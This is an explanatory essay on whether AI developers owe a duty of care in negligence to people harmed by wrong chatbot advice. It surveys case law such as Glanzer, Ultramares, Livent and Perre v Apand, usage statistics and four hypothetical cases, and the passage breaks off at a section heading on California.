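# Do AI developers owe a duty of care to people harmed by a model's advice?

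## What a duty of care is and why careless words are treated separately

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person in a particular way. It is part of negligence, the area of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that lets people recover money from those whose carelessness has harmed them. In England, the United States, Canada and other common-law countries, judges have developed most of this law case by case. They have imposed duties far more readily on drivers and manufacturers than on people whose careless words cause harm.

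Conversational AI models such as ChatGPT now answer questions about tax, illness and debt for hundreds of millions of people, and some of the answers are wrong. The law is largely unsettled on whether their developers owe a duty of care to people harmed by a wrong answer. Jasper Wong, writing about English law in the magazine *Counsel*, calls the question "entirely open" and finds only one decision directly on point, from a Canadian small claims tribunal. Wong thinks there are so few decisions because a person who loses a modest sum on a chatbot's answer has little reason to sue a company like OpenAI.

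### The elements of a negligence claim

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty (acting less carefully than a reasonable person would have), causation and damage. According to UBC Wiki, courts have counted between two and five elements, usually four. Courts that count five split causation into whether the harm would have happened without the careless act and whether it is too remote from that act.

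The judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* preferred to ask six questions. The first two are whether negligence law covers this kind of harm at all and which risks the defendant had to guard against, and these come before any question about what the defendant did. A doctor had wrongly led a woman to believe she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. She later had a son with haemophilia and unrelated autism. The doctor had to pay the costs of the haemophilia but not of the autism, because the consultation had concerned only haemophilia.

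Duty matters most for AI developers because a judge can decide it as a question of law, without hearing evidence of carelessness. Breach and causation depend on facts, and in the United States they usually go to a jury. A defendant can therefore ask the judge to dismiss a claim even if every fact alleged in it is true. Without a duty, a claim fails early even if the claimant could have proved carelessness, causation and loss, as the law professor Jane Bambauer points out in *Negligent AI Speech*, an essay whose introduction appears in a *Journal of Free Speech Law* post on The Volokh Conspiracy.

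When a gas storage well leaked in Los Angeles, residents left the Porter Ranch neighbourhood and local businesses lost their customers. According to Justia's case summary, *Southern California Gas Leak Co. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, the gas company argued that negligence law did not cover losses of this kind. The trial judge let the claims go on, but an appeal court reversed, and in 2019 the Supreme Court of California agreed with the appeal court. Justice Cuéllar, in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, took the businesses' factual allegations as true and still found that the company owed them no duty, so it did not matter how careless the company had been.

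A developer that wins at this stage normally avoids having to hand over its test results or let lawyers question its engineers about known errors. A high court's ruling that no duty exists also disposes of every similar claim in the jurisdiction, whereas a jury's finding that one developer took enough care settles only that dispute. English judges are warier of dismissing claims on assumed facts where the law is still developing, so a first chatbot case there might go to trial before the court decided whether a duty existed.

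### Bodies, property, money and feelings

The Porter Ranch businesses lost their case because the only harm they had suffered was lost income. Lawyers call a loss of money "pure economic loss" when it does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. If the gas had exploded and burned down their shops, few judges would have hesitated to find a duty of care.

The line between financial loss that results from property damage and purely financial loss can be fine. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1973, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value lost by the metal in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that batch. It recovered nothing for the four further batches it could not melt while the power was off, though the same careless digging had caused both losses.

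The best argument for such a line is that physical damage has limits, while financial loss can keep spreading. An explosion harms the people and buildings near it, but a shop's lost income also affects its suppliers, their staff and the places where those staff spend their wages. Cuéllar's opinion rests largely on these "intractable line-drawing problems". Another argument is that some financial losses are partly offset by gains elsewhere. A customer who avoids Porter Ranch buys lunch at another café, which gains some of what the first one loses, whereas a pedestrian's injury brings no matching gain to anyone. A further argument, that people can protect their finances through contracts and insurance, works better for a steel factory than for someone filling in a tax return. None of these arguments depends on financial loss mattering less to the person who suffers it, and a family that loses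 its savings may be worse off than one dealing with a broken wrist.

Courts treat emotional harm similarly. A claimant with a physical injury recovers damages for the pain and anxiety that come with it, but distress alone is seldom enough. English courts generally require a recognised psychiatric illness. American courts commonly ask whether the claimant was in physical danger or saw a close relative hurt.

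Careless words mostly cause the kinds of harm that courts protect against least. A wrong figure in a set of accounts, for example, causes only financial loss, and only when somebody believes it and acts on it. A copied statement can also mislead its thousandth reader as easily as its first, so judges fear indeterminate liability, meaning liability whose amount, duration or class of claimants nobody can know when the statement is made. Until 1963 English law recognised almost no duty to take care over statements outside a contract. Courts now allow claims for negligent misstatement (American courts usually call it negligent misrepresentation), which is a false statement made without reasonable care on which someone relies to their loss. Where the loss is purely economic, courts require a special relationship, a closeness between speaker and listener that sets the listener apart from the general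 public.

### Lies, broken contracts and damaged reputations

Three other legal claims can arise from a false statement, and each asks for something different.

Deceit requires dishonesty, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false, or made it without believing it or caring whether it was true. Someone who honestly believes a statement is not liable for deceit, however foolish the belief. Deceit is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer because nobody at the company read the answer before the user did, so nobody there believed or disbelieved it. A developer may know that its model gets some tax questions wrong without knowing that a particular answer is wrong. Deceit is easier to imagine in the company's own public statements, for instance if it advertised an accuracy rate that it knew to be false.

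Breach of contract depends on what the parties agreed. A contract may promise a result, so that failing to deliver it is a breach however much care was taken, or it may promise only reasonable skill. It can also limit what the customer may recover. Wong notes that a professional adviser in England commonly owes the client a duty in tort as well as in contract, and argues that the same would hold for chatbots that take over paid advisory work. Contract rarely helps outsiders, because generally only the parties can sue on it.

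Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, rather than the person who relies on it. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named accountant has a conviction for fraud, the accountant has a claim for the damage to their reputation. A user who took bad tax advice from the same chatbot would have to claim in negligence or contract, because the advice did not damage the user's reputation.

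### How a model answers, and who stands behind the answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities come from training, first on predicting the next token across vast amounts of text and then on examples and feedback that favour good answers. No separate step in this process checks whether the answer is true. If a threshold changed last year, a rare exception applies or the user left out a fact, the model can produce a false sentence that reads as smoothly as a true one. Many products now search the web or work through intermediate reasoning before they answer, which removes many errors, but a search can still return an outdated page. A confident tone is not a reliable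 sign of accuracy either, because models differ in calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

Several parties may be involved between this process and the harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a market in which model providers supply other businesses, which then serve users. The developer is the company that trains the model, and it may also run the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a business that offers a model to its own customers or uses it in its own services.

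In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian decision that Wong found, the airline's website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a refund, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars. The case is slight support for a duty on developers, because the claim was against the airline as deployer and the tribunal member accepted that a duty existed without citing authority for it.

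Each party knows something the others do not. The developer can test and retrain the model, the deployer knows what its customers want from it, and the user knows the facts of the problem. Gabison and Xian argue that users are badly placed to spot a defect and often cannot repair it, which is a reason to hold the provider liable. But they also note that providers cannot foresee every use of their systems and resist taking on a risk they cannot measure.

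### How many people ask for advice

Practical advice has become the largest category of ChatGPT use, making up 28.1% of requests in OpenAI's data (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Much of this advice carries little legal risk, so figures by subject are more useful.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026) found a similar total, 32% over the past year. In February, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20% of adults said they used chatbots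 for medical advice. The gap is probably due more to wording than to four months of growth in use, since someone who asks what a lab result means may not think of the reply as advice.

Records of actual conversations don't depend on how people describe their own habits. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of US volunteers and classed 10.2% as mainly about health. Another 7.8% involved politics, government or law, and just over half of those, about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Volunteers may differ from other users. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). In July the company began to let US users connect their medical records, according to its *Launching Health in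 ChatGPT* (2026). An answer that draws on one person's records looks more like a consultation than a published health guide.

The best figures on AI use for legal problems are British. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 233 of the 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years had discussed it with a chatbot. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on AI alone. Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) reports that the share using chatbots was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The survey ended in January, so use may well be higher now.

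About one in five Americans who sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI, according to a Gallup poll from the spring. Morga (2026) reports this result, but the headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, omits that the figure covers only people who sought advice. El Issa, in *Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice*, found in June that 26% of US adults had asked a chatbot about their personal finances. Of those 496 people, 27% had acted on the advice. Among those who acted, 29% said it had hurt their finances and 39% said it had helped. Roughly 40 people therefore reported harm, based on their own judgment, which is far too few to show how often such advice does damage.

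Many users overestimate their protection. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), states that general-purpose AI tools are outside the regulator's remit. In the FCA's July survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40, 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated. Katten's *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors* adds that 32% wrongly expected the official compensation or complaints schemes to cover them. For people in that position, a private claim may be the only route to compensation.

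### Four cases

This report uses four invented cases as test examples throughout. They differ in whether the harmed person used the model and whether the harm is financial or physical. In each case, the developer itself runs the chatbot, and reasonable testing would have caught the error.

In the tax case, a self-employed decorator asks whether she must charge her customers sales tax. The answer she gets is no, based on an out-of-date threshold. Two years later the tax authority bills her for $9,000 in unpaid tax and penalties, which she can no longer collect from her customers.

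In the symptom case, a fifty-year-old man types that he has had pressure in his chest and an aching jaw since lunch. The reply attributes the symptoms to indigestion and suggests seeing a doctor if they last until Monday. He has a heart attack that night and survives with permanent damage that prompt treatment would have prevented.

In the forwarded case, a baker uploads her accounts to a chatbot and asks whether her business can afford a $200,000 loan. The chatbot mistakes a debt for income and gives a favourable assessment. She sends the assessment to a private lender, who relies on it and loses most of the money when the bakery fails. The lender is a third party, meaning someone who was harmed by the answer but exchanged no messages with the model.

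In the bystander case, a man asks a chatbot whether he can drive after his first dose of a new allergy medicine. The answer is yes, with no mention that the drug causes drowsiness. He falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist who has never used a chatbot, breaking her spine.

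## The fear of indeterminate liability

The lender in the forwarded case has much the same complaint as a New York finance company that lost in court in 1931. In 1922 the same court had ruled for bean merchants who also relied on a document someone else had paid for. Benjamin Cardozo wrote both opinions, and judges in several countries still start from them when deciding who may sue over careless statements.

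### The weighers and the auditors

In July 1918 the firm Glanzer Brothers was buying 905 bags of beans at a price set by weight. The seller hired public weighers, told them who the buyer was and asked them to send the buyer a copy of their certificate. They certified the weight as 228,380 pounds. Glanzer Brothers paid based on that figure, then found when it resold the beans that they weighed 11,854 pounds less. It had overpaid by $1,261.26, and it sued the weighers, with whom it had no contract.

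One appeal court threw out the buyer's claim for lack of a contract, and a second restored it. In *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo (1922) held that the buyer needed no contract. The weighers knew that the buyer's use of their certificate was the "end and aim of the transaction", and they had sent it a copy so that it would pay. Cardozo compared them to a surgeon who sets a child's arm badly and is liable to the child even though the father pays the bill. He suggested that a casual reply given out of courtesy might carry no such duty. A chatbot's answer falls between the two. The developer offers answers as a service and knows that people act on them, but it does not know about the particular purchase, tax return or illness.

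The 1931 case concerned the accountants Touche, Niven & Co., who audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that relied on loans. Stern's balance sheet for the end of 1923 showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843.07 of invented sales to the ledger, and a jury could find that the auditors never checked the entry against the seventeen invoices behind it, which had no shipping numbers. The auditors gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. They knew that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders, but nobody told them which ones. One copy went to Ultramares, a finance company that had required a certified balance sheet before it would lend. Ultramares made several loans to Stern, which went bankrupt in January 1925.

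A jury awarded Ultramares, a lender, $187,576.32 for auditors' negligence. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) agreed that the evidence supported a finding of carelessness but rejected the claim because the auditors owed the lender no duty of care. He reasoned that if they did, a "thoughtless slip or blunder" could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

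Ultramares had also alleged fraud. The court revived that claim and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had dismissed it without letting the jury consider it. The auditors had certified, as something they knew, that the balance sheet matched the books. If they had never checked, they had claimed knowledge they lacked, which the law treats as fraud even when the speaker believes the statement. The same court later confirmed, in *State Street Trust Co. v. Ernst*, that giving an opinion can also be fraud if its grounds are too flimsy for anyone to have believed it. Lenders could therefore still sue an auditor for fraud, though not for negligence.

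Both the weighers and the auditors knew that someone outside their contract would rely on their work. Cardozo distinguished the cases by purpose. He reasoned that the weight certificate was mainly for the buyer, whereas the audit was mainly for Stern's company, and lenders' use of it was incidental. The 32 copies are hard to reconcile with that description, because a company has little use for 32 copies of its own balance sheet except to show them to other people.

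A more convincing difference is how much each defendant could know in advance. The weighers had one shipment and one named buyer, who could never overpay by more than the price of the beans. The auditors knew only what sort of people would read the balance sheet. Even the number of copies was a poor guide to the possible losses, because a single copy led to many loans.

Cardozo also had a reason unrelated to indeterminacy. New York courts had spent decades working out when a false statement counts as fraud, and had turned away people who could prove only carelessness. If carelessness had been enough all along, that effort was wasted. He thought the legislature should make so large a change.

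### Amount, time and class

Cardozo's phrase covers three separate unknowns, one of which is the amount. The amount is indeterminate when the loss depends on what the reader decides to do with the statement. Ultramares could have lent $1,000 or $1 million on the same balance sheet. In the tax case, the bill depends on how much the decorator earns, which the developer learns only if she mentions it. In the forwarded case, the baker's question includes the figure, $200,000.

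Liability lasts for an indeterminate time when nobody can say how long people will rely on a statement. A balance sheet describes a company on one day, but a lender may read it months later. The decorator undercharged her customers for two years because of one answer.

The class of possible claimants is indeterminate when the speaker cannot tell who will rely on the advice. The class can be known even when the amount of liability is not. For example, a broker who tells one client that a share is safe knows who may lose money, but not how much the client will invest.

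In *Deloitte & Touche v. Livent Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the three separately. Livent was an entertainment company that collapsed after an accounting fraud came to light in 1998. Deloitte had approved its 1997 accounts without uncovering the fraud, and Livent's receiver argued that the company would have lost less if a proper audit had exposed the fraud earlier. The court reduced the damages from 84.75 million to 40.425 million Canadian dollars.

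The majority did not regard Deloitte's liability as indeterminate. It wrote that "[i]ndeterminate liability is liability of a specific character, not of a specific amount" (quoted in Siskinds' *Case commentary*, 2017). Livent was the only claimant, even if its creditors would share the money. The purposes of the audit also limited the value of the claim. Deloitte had audited the accounts to protect the company from undetected errors and to let shareholders supervise the managers, so it was liable only for losses connected with those purposes.

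Deloitte escaped liability over documents that Livent had used to sell debt to investors. *Deloitte v Livent* (Fish and Kuepfer, 2018) explains that those documents existed to attract investment, and the shareholders could not rely on them to supervise management.

The limit on time came from the requirement that a company have its accounts audited every year, so that each audit replaces the last. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Partially Upholds Judgment Against Former Livent Auditor* reads the judgment as implicitly limiting the damages from one audit opinion to a single year's losses. A chatbot's answer is not automatically replaced in this way. Some answers expire quickly, as advice about chest pain does within hours, but an answer about tax thresholds may look as reliable two years later as it did on the day it was given.

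The majority also gave indeterminacy a smaller role than Cardozo had, calling it a "residual policy consideration" that other reasons can outweigh. According to Mondaq, three judges would have dismissed the whole claim, partly because Livent had not properly proved that Deloitte's failings towards Livent's shareholders had caused the company any loss. That objection concerns causation rather than indeterminacy. The amount of liability remains a difficulty, though, because a yearly limit doesn't stop a failing company from losing an enormous sum within the year.

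### The argument against a general duty

The case against a general duty of care for words that cause financial loss runs as follows:

1. Words can travel to any number of people.
2. The speaker therefore cannot foresee the losses, or set a price that covers them.
3. Liability for all of them would be out of proportion to the carelessness.
4. People who rely on the words can protect themselves through contracts, checks or insurance.
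5. So the law should impose no general duty to take care over such words.

Cardozo's 1931 opinion contains most of this. The point about self-protection plays a larger part in later cases.

#### Do words travel without limit?

Cardozo cited an earlier New York decision that a stock-ticker service was not liable to a broker's customer who had relied on a careless report. He thought that if the customer had won, newspapers would have been the next to face liability. In a decision excerpted in Harvard University's *Economic Harm*, a Massachusetts court followed Cardozo for the related reason that the client controls who sees an auditor's report once the auditor hands it over.

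Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot composes each answer for one person in a private conversation. The answer goes further only if the user passes it on, as the baker does. But the same error can reach many people without anyone forwarding it, because a model that has learned an outdated threshold may mislead thousands of decorators in separate conversations. Any problem would be the number of claimants, since they all have accounts and the developer has a record of what the model told each of them unless it has deleted the conversation.

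The strongest objection to treating words specially comes from the law on defective products. By 1931, a careless carmaker already owed a duty to drivers it had never dealt with, under Cardozo's own decision in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). When a badly made wheel leaves the factory, nobody knows when it will break, whom it will hurt or how badly. All three of Cardozo's unknowns are present, yet the maker is liable. In *Accountants' Liability for Negligence*, Septimus (1979) noted that courts had all but abandoned the contract requirement for products, and thought that similar policy goals applied to accountants.

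The usual reply is that physical harm is naturally limited, while financial loss can keep spreading. The same argument counted against the Porter Ranch businesses. Cardozo drew this contrast between a manufacturer's "physical force" and "the explosive power resident in words". *Tort Liability for Economic Loss* (1972) found that courts had long given a pragmatic explanation for their reluctance to compensate indirect financial loss, starting with the physical consequences of carelessness.

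The reply works for a single accident, but it is weaker for a whole product line. A fault in a million wheels can injure many people the maker could never have named. The maker can bear that exposure because it can count its sales and estimate how often wheels fail. A developer can likewise count conversations and test how often the model gets tax questions wrong. It knows much less about what each wrong answer costs, because a user who loses money may never tell the company. The reply also does not apply to the symptom and bystander cases, where the harm is physical.

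#### Can the speaker foresee the losses?

Australian courts had to decide how much foresight is enough in a case about potatoes. A company, Apand, carelessly introduced bacterial wilt, a plant disease, to a farm in South Australia. The disease never reached the Perre family's land, two or three kilometres away. But Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an infected farm, so the Perres and their businesses lost that market for five years, a pure economic loss. Two lower courts found no duty, partly because they saw no rational way to distinguish the Perres from an indefinite number of other people.

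In *Perre v Apand Pty Ltd* (1999), the High Court of Australia reversed the lower courts. Chief Justice Gleeson pointed to internal communications in which Apand had acknowledged the need to protect growers within 20 kilometres of an affected farm. The company had foreseen both the harm and who was likely to suffer it.

In the same case, Justice McHugh gave the clearest account of what "indeterminate" means. Liability is indeterminate only when nobody can realistically calculate it. That depends on whether the defendant knew, or ought to have known, roughly how many claims to expect and of what kind, not on the number or size of the claims. An earlier judge had wanted the defendant to foresee loss to a specific individual, but McHugh thought that too strict and would accept a class whose members the defendant could have identified. For example, a company that spoils the market for every farm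 within 20 kilometres can find those farms on a map, even if there are hundreds of them.

McHugh did limit liability for what lawyers call the ripple effect, the spread of one business's loss to its suppliers and beyond. As a general rule, he would allow claims only by the first people harmed by the carelessness. In the tax case, the decorator could claim, but a van dealer who missed a sale because the decorator could no longer afford a van could not.

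The private lender is harder to classify. He read the assessment and relied on it himself, so his loss doesn't merely follow from the baker's, but the developer had no list that would have identified him.

Whether a developer's exposure passes McHugh's test depends on whether a statistical forecast counts as calculation. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. A developer might make a similar forecast for wrong tax answers and improve it as claims came in. But McHugh was writing about growers whom Apand could have located, and a court might refuse to apply his words to statistics about hundreds of millions of strangers who ask about all kinds of subjects. The forecast is easier to defend for a tax or health product with a defined purpose than for a general chatbot.

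#### Is the liability out of proportion?

In an earlier Australian case about a dredge that broke an oil pipeline, Justice Gibbs imagined a moment's inattention that costs tens of thousands of people money. He said that compensating them all would impose "a burden out of all proportion to his wrong". McHugh answered that this is an objection to large liability, not to indeterminate liability. He added that courts readily find a duty when one accident injures many people or destroys a great deal of property, although the same objection about proportion should apply there.

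The auditors in *Ultramares* had good reasons to distrust the company's books, so "thoughtless slip" does not describe their audit very well either. They had found errors of $303,863.20 in an inventory that the company had put at $347,219.08. They had also learned that the company had pledged the same customer debts to two, three and even four banks at once. Given those warnings, an award of $187,576.32 does not look wildly excessive, though other lenders might have followed with claims of their own.

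Auditors in 1931 worked without authoritative standards, and even in 1938 New York's professional society let them take management's word for the quantity of goods in stock. The profession has since adopted detailed rules, and Septimus argues that these leave no reason to protect auditors who make careless mistakes. But while the rules help auditors avoid mistakes, they don't help them predict who will read the accounts, so the argument doesn't resolve the fear of liability to an indeterminate class.

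The idea of a momentary lapse fits AI developers badly, because the relevant carelessness lies in decisions they make over weeks or months, such as releasing a model without testing it on current tax rules. One such decision affects every later conversation about tax, so a large total loss may reflect how much the decision mattered.

A low price, however, is an argument against liability. Goldberg (2002), in *A Reexamination of Glanzer v. Shepard*, recalls that in a 1928 case Cardozo inferred from a water company's low rates that it could not have meant to take on the risk of liability. A developer that charges nothing for an answer could make the same argument more strongly. But Goldberg also notes that Cardozo never asked what the bean weighers in *Glanzer* had earned for their work, so he did not apply the reasoning consistently.

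#### Can people protect themselves?

Ultramares could have protected itself. It was a professional lender with $165,000 at stake in its last three loans alone, and it could have hired its own accountants, charged more interest or insisted on better security. It took no security for some of its loans.

Goldberg argues that even Glanzer Brothers, the buyer, had ways to protect itself. It could have agreed in advance with the seller and the weighers who would bear the cost of a mistake. It might also have recovered the overpayment from the seller, but there is no sign that it tried. Goldberg suggests that the sale contract may have ruled this out by making the weighers' figure final, as such contracts often do, but the contract never came into evidence. If he is right, the leading case for protecting people who rely on careless words involved a business that may have needed little protection.

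McHugh made this idea part of the Australian test. A claimant who could reasonably have guarded against the loss will usually fail, and McHugh gave the example of sophisticated investors who had sued an auditor. The Perres could not have protected themselves in this way, because they had no dealings with Apand and could not have bargained with it. He gave insurance little weight, because judges often wrongly assume that it is easy to buy.

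The private lender in the forwarded case looks much like Ultramares. He could have asked for the accounts themselves and paid somebody to read them. The decorator is in a weaker position because she cannot negotiate the chatbot's terms, and ordinary household insurance is unlikely to cover a tax bill. She could have checked the threshold on the tax authority's website, probably in a few minutes, but only if something had made her doubt the answer. In the British survey of legal disputes, only 6% of those who used a chatbot relied on AI alone. That is evidence that users can protect themselves when a dispute is already under way and they know the stakes. It is weaker evidence that they would check a plain no to a routine question.

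#### How far does the conclusion reach?

Even if every premise held, the argument would rule out only a general duty to anyone who might rely on the advice. It would leave room for the duty in *Glanzer*, where the weighers knew who the buyer was and what the buyer would do. The premises are weaker for a user who asks a question and gets a personal reply than for an unknown reader of a document that circulates freely.

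Judges have also limited claims for financial loss for reasons other than indeterminacy. Gleeson worried that a broad duty would upset what businesses had agreed in their contracts. McHugh wanted to protect people's freedom to pursue their own interests even when they know others will lose money, as when a shop cuts its prices and takes business from a rival. That freedom does little to protect a developer whose model gives a wrong answer about sales tax, because the developer has a legitimate interest in selling a cheap general service but not in the error.

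Removing the fear of indeterminate liability does not by itself create a duty. In an Ontario case, clients of the securities firm Buckingham sued its auditor over reports sent to the provincial regulator. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Limits Auditor Liability to Non-Clients* recounts that a judge found the auditor knew who the clients were and that its total exposure was the sum of their accounts. The appeal court still found no duty, because the auditor's relationship with the clients was not close enough. It also doubted the judge's facts. Mondaq's *Auditor Liability Revisited* notes that the firm's clients and their accounts changed regularly, and that there was no evidence the clients had relied on the reports. An AI developer's users change even faster, but they do read the model's answers, and some act on them.

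## How courts decide who may rely on a statement

Buckingham's auditor was not held liable even though the trial judge found that it knew who the firm's clients were. Knowing that somebody will read a statement rarely creates a duty by itself, so courts must decide what else the speaker must have known or done. American courts have mostly debated how much an auditor must know about an outsider's plans. English and Canadian courts look more at what the speaker undertook to do and for what purpose. Most of the leading cases concern auditors, bankers or lawyers, and the person who relied on them was usually a business or an investor.

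### Near-privity in New York

After *Ultramares* (1931), New York's highest court let some outsiders sue an accountant if their relationship came close to "privity", the relationship between the parties to a contract. In 1977 it allowed a claim by one of 40 investors in a partnership. The partnership agreement required a yearly audit, and the investors relied on the tax returns the accountant prepared to complete their own. They were a small, fixed group, unlike the unknown lenders in *Ultramares*.

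The current test comes from *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), in which the court decided two lenders' cases together. To sue a borrower's accountants for negligence, a lender must show that:

1. the accountants knew the client would use their report for a particular purpose;
2. they knew that a particular party was meant to rely on it for that purpose; and
3. they did something that linked them to that party and showed that they understood its reliance.

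Credit Alliance lost because Andersen had never dealt with it. The other lender, European American Bank, could pursue its claim because it alleged that the borrower's accountants had discussed the borrower's finances with it, in person and in writing, throughout the loan.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In *SEC. PAC. v. Peat Marwick* (1992), the New York Court of Appeals considered a claim by a lender, Security Pacific, against the auditors of Top Brass, a retail chain. While Security Pacific was deciding whether to lend to Top Brass, its vice-president phoned the audit partner and said that Security Pacific would rely on the audit. The partner replied that the auditors were comfortable with the accounts. The auditors' files listed Security Pacific as a possible lender. Security Pacific and another bank lent about $40 million, Top Brass went bankrupt, and Security Pacific put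 its loss at $8 million or more.

The court dismissed the claim. It reasoned that if one call were enough to create a duty, every lender would make one, and the auditor would end up insuring loans it had no chance to assess. The evidence of reliance was also weak. Security Pacific's staff were already circulating the recommendation to lend when the vice-president called, and the recommendation mentioned neither the audit nor the call.

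The court's worry about unwanted calls is reasonable, but the partner could have declined to discuss the audit instead of reassuring the caller. A few weeks later, in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the Supreme Court of California raised a different objection. In New York, an auditor may know exactly which lender will use a report, and for which loan, and still owe that lender no duty of care because the two never made contact. The California judges found no explanation in *Credit Alliance* of why contact should matter so much.

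### A known group and a known transaction

Most American courts have chosen a wider test, written by the American Law Institute. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes Restatements, which are summaries of the law that courts may adopt. Section 552 of its Restatement (Second) of Torts covers people who supply false information in the course of their business, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. According to vLex's *Negligent Misrepresentation*, which sets out the wording that Arizona recognises, the information must be for the guidance of others in business. A careless supplier is liable for the financial loss of those who justifiably rely on it, within two limits:

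- The claimant must be the person, or one of a limited group, whom the supplier means to guide or knows that the client means to guide.
- The loss must come from the transaction that the supplier or client had in mind, or one substantially like it.

The supplier need not have met the claimant or known its name. One of the Restatement's illustrations concerns an auditor whose client wants a $50,000 bank loan. The auditor may be liable to the bank that makes the loan, even if the client had named a different bank. But if the auditor took the job on the understanding that only one bank would see the report, other banks cannot sue.

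A claim can also fail because the transaction changed. If a supplier reads a company's accounts to decide whether to sell it goods on credit, but then uses them to buy control of the company, the auditor is not liable for that much larger risk. An auditor doing a routine yearly audit also owes no duty of care to lenders in general, even though it knows that companies often show lenders their accounts.

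These limits are meant mostly to let auditors set their price according to their possible liability. An auditor seldom cares which bank makes a loan, but the loan's size and type determine how much a mistake could cost. If the auditor knows that an outsider is considering a $10 million investment, it can charge more, check more or turn the work down.

Howard Wiener, a Californian judge, objected in 1983 that section 552 makes liability depend on chance. Two lenders may rely on identical reports in the same way, yet only one can sue because only one borrower told the auditor about the loan. The Supreme Court of California replied that holding an auditor liable for mere carelessness is fair because the auditor knew about the loan. This reasoning addresses fairness to auditors better than fairness to lenders, who may not know what the borrower said. William Prosser, who led the drafting of section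 552, was not fully satisfied with its wording and told the institute that "if anyone can do better, it will be most welcome".

Courts still require claimants to belong to a limited group. King & Spalding's *Ohio Court of Appeals Affirms Summary Judgment Dismissal of Claims* (2023) describes a failed claim by investors against their company's accountants. The accountants' "general knowledge" that the business had investors did not place these investors in a limited group. The court also found that the investors had not justifiably relied on the figures.

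In 2020 the institute replaced section 552 with section 5 of its Restatement (Third) on economic harm. The new section keeps the limits on the group and the transaction. Ward Farnsworth, who led the drafting, writes in The ALI Adviser's *Torts* that the aim was to take the best ideas from commentators while following the direction of the cases. Section 5 does not cover careless misstatements that parties make to each other while negotiating or performing their contract. Contract law deals with most of those.

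### Foreseeability in New Jersey

Harry and Barry Rosenblum sold their catalogue showrooms to Giant Stores in 1972 for shares in Giant. Giant's accounts included assets it did not own and left out large debts, but its auditors, Touche Ross, had approved them. When the fraud came to light in 1973, the shares became worthless. Touche had finished one of the two audits months before the merger talks began, so the lower courts dismissed the negligence claim based on that audit.

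In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey restored that claim. It held that an auditor owes a duty to anyone who receives the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose and relies on them for that purpose, provided that the auditor should reasonably have foreseen that they would receive them. Touche therefore did not need to know about the Rosenblums when it did the work.

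Like Septimus, the court compared auditors with manufacturers. New Jersey had even let buyers recover purely financial losses from a manufacturer with whom they had no contract, and the judges saw no reason to protect a careless auditor more than a careless manufacturer. They also thought the audit had changed. It had once mainly helped managers find errors and theft, but investors and lenders had come to depend on it.

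Touche warned that a wider duty would lead to financial catastrophe. The court was unconvinced, because federal securities law already made auditors liable to some investors they had never met, and auditors had still been able to buy insurance. The court thought that a wider duty would make auditors more careful and that they could pass much of the extra cost on to their clients.

Under the New Jersey rule, claimants had to prove that the auditor's carelessness caused their loss, and their own carelessness could reduce or defeat the claim. They also had to have received the accounts from the company itself, which excluded a fund manager who obtained them elsewhere. The Supreme Court of California criticized this restriction because an auditor can foresee an investor getting a copy from a stockbroker just as easily as from the company. This is a good objection, because if foreseeability is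 the reason for the duty, a limit based on who handed over the copy needs a separate justification, and the New Jersey judges did not give one.

By 1992 only two other state high courts had backed foreseeability, and Mississippi's had done so in remarks that its decision did not depend on. New Jersey's legislature abandoned the test in 1995. *Cast Art Industries, LLC v. KPMG LLP* shows how far the law then moved. Cast Art merged with a rival whose accounts KPMG had audited. The rival had been booking sales before it shipped the goods. A jury awarded $31.8 million, but in 2012 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered judgment for KPMG.

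Under the 1995 statute, the accountant must have known when it took on the job that a specific outsider would use the work for a specific transaction, or have agreed to this later with its client. It must also have known that the outsider intended to rely on the work, and have told the outsider that it understood this. KPMG had accepted the audit before Cast Art became interested in the merger, and learning about the merger during the audit did not amount to agreeing that Cast Art could use the results.

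### Why California rejected foreseeability

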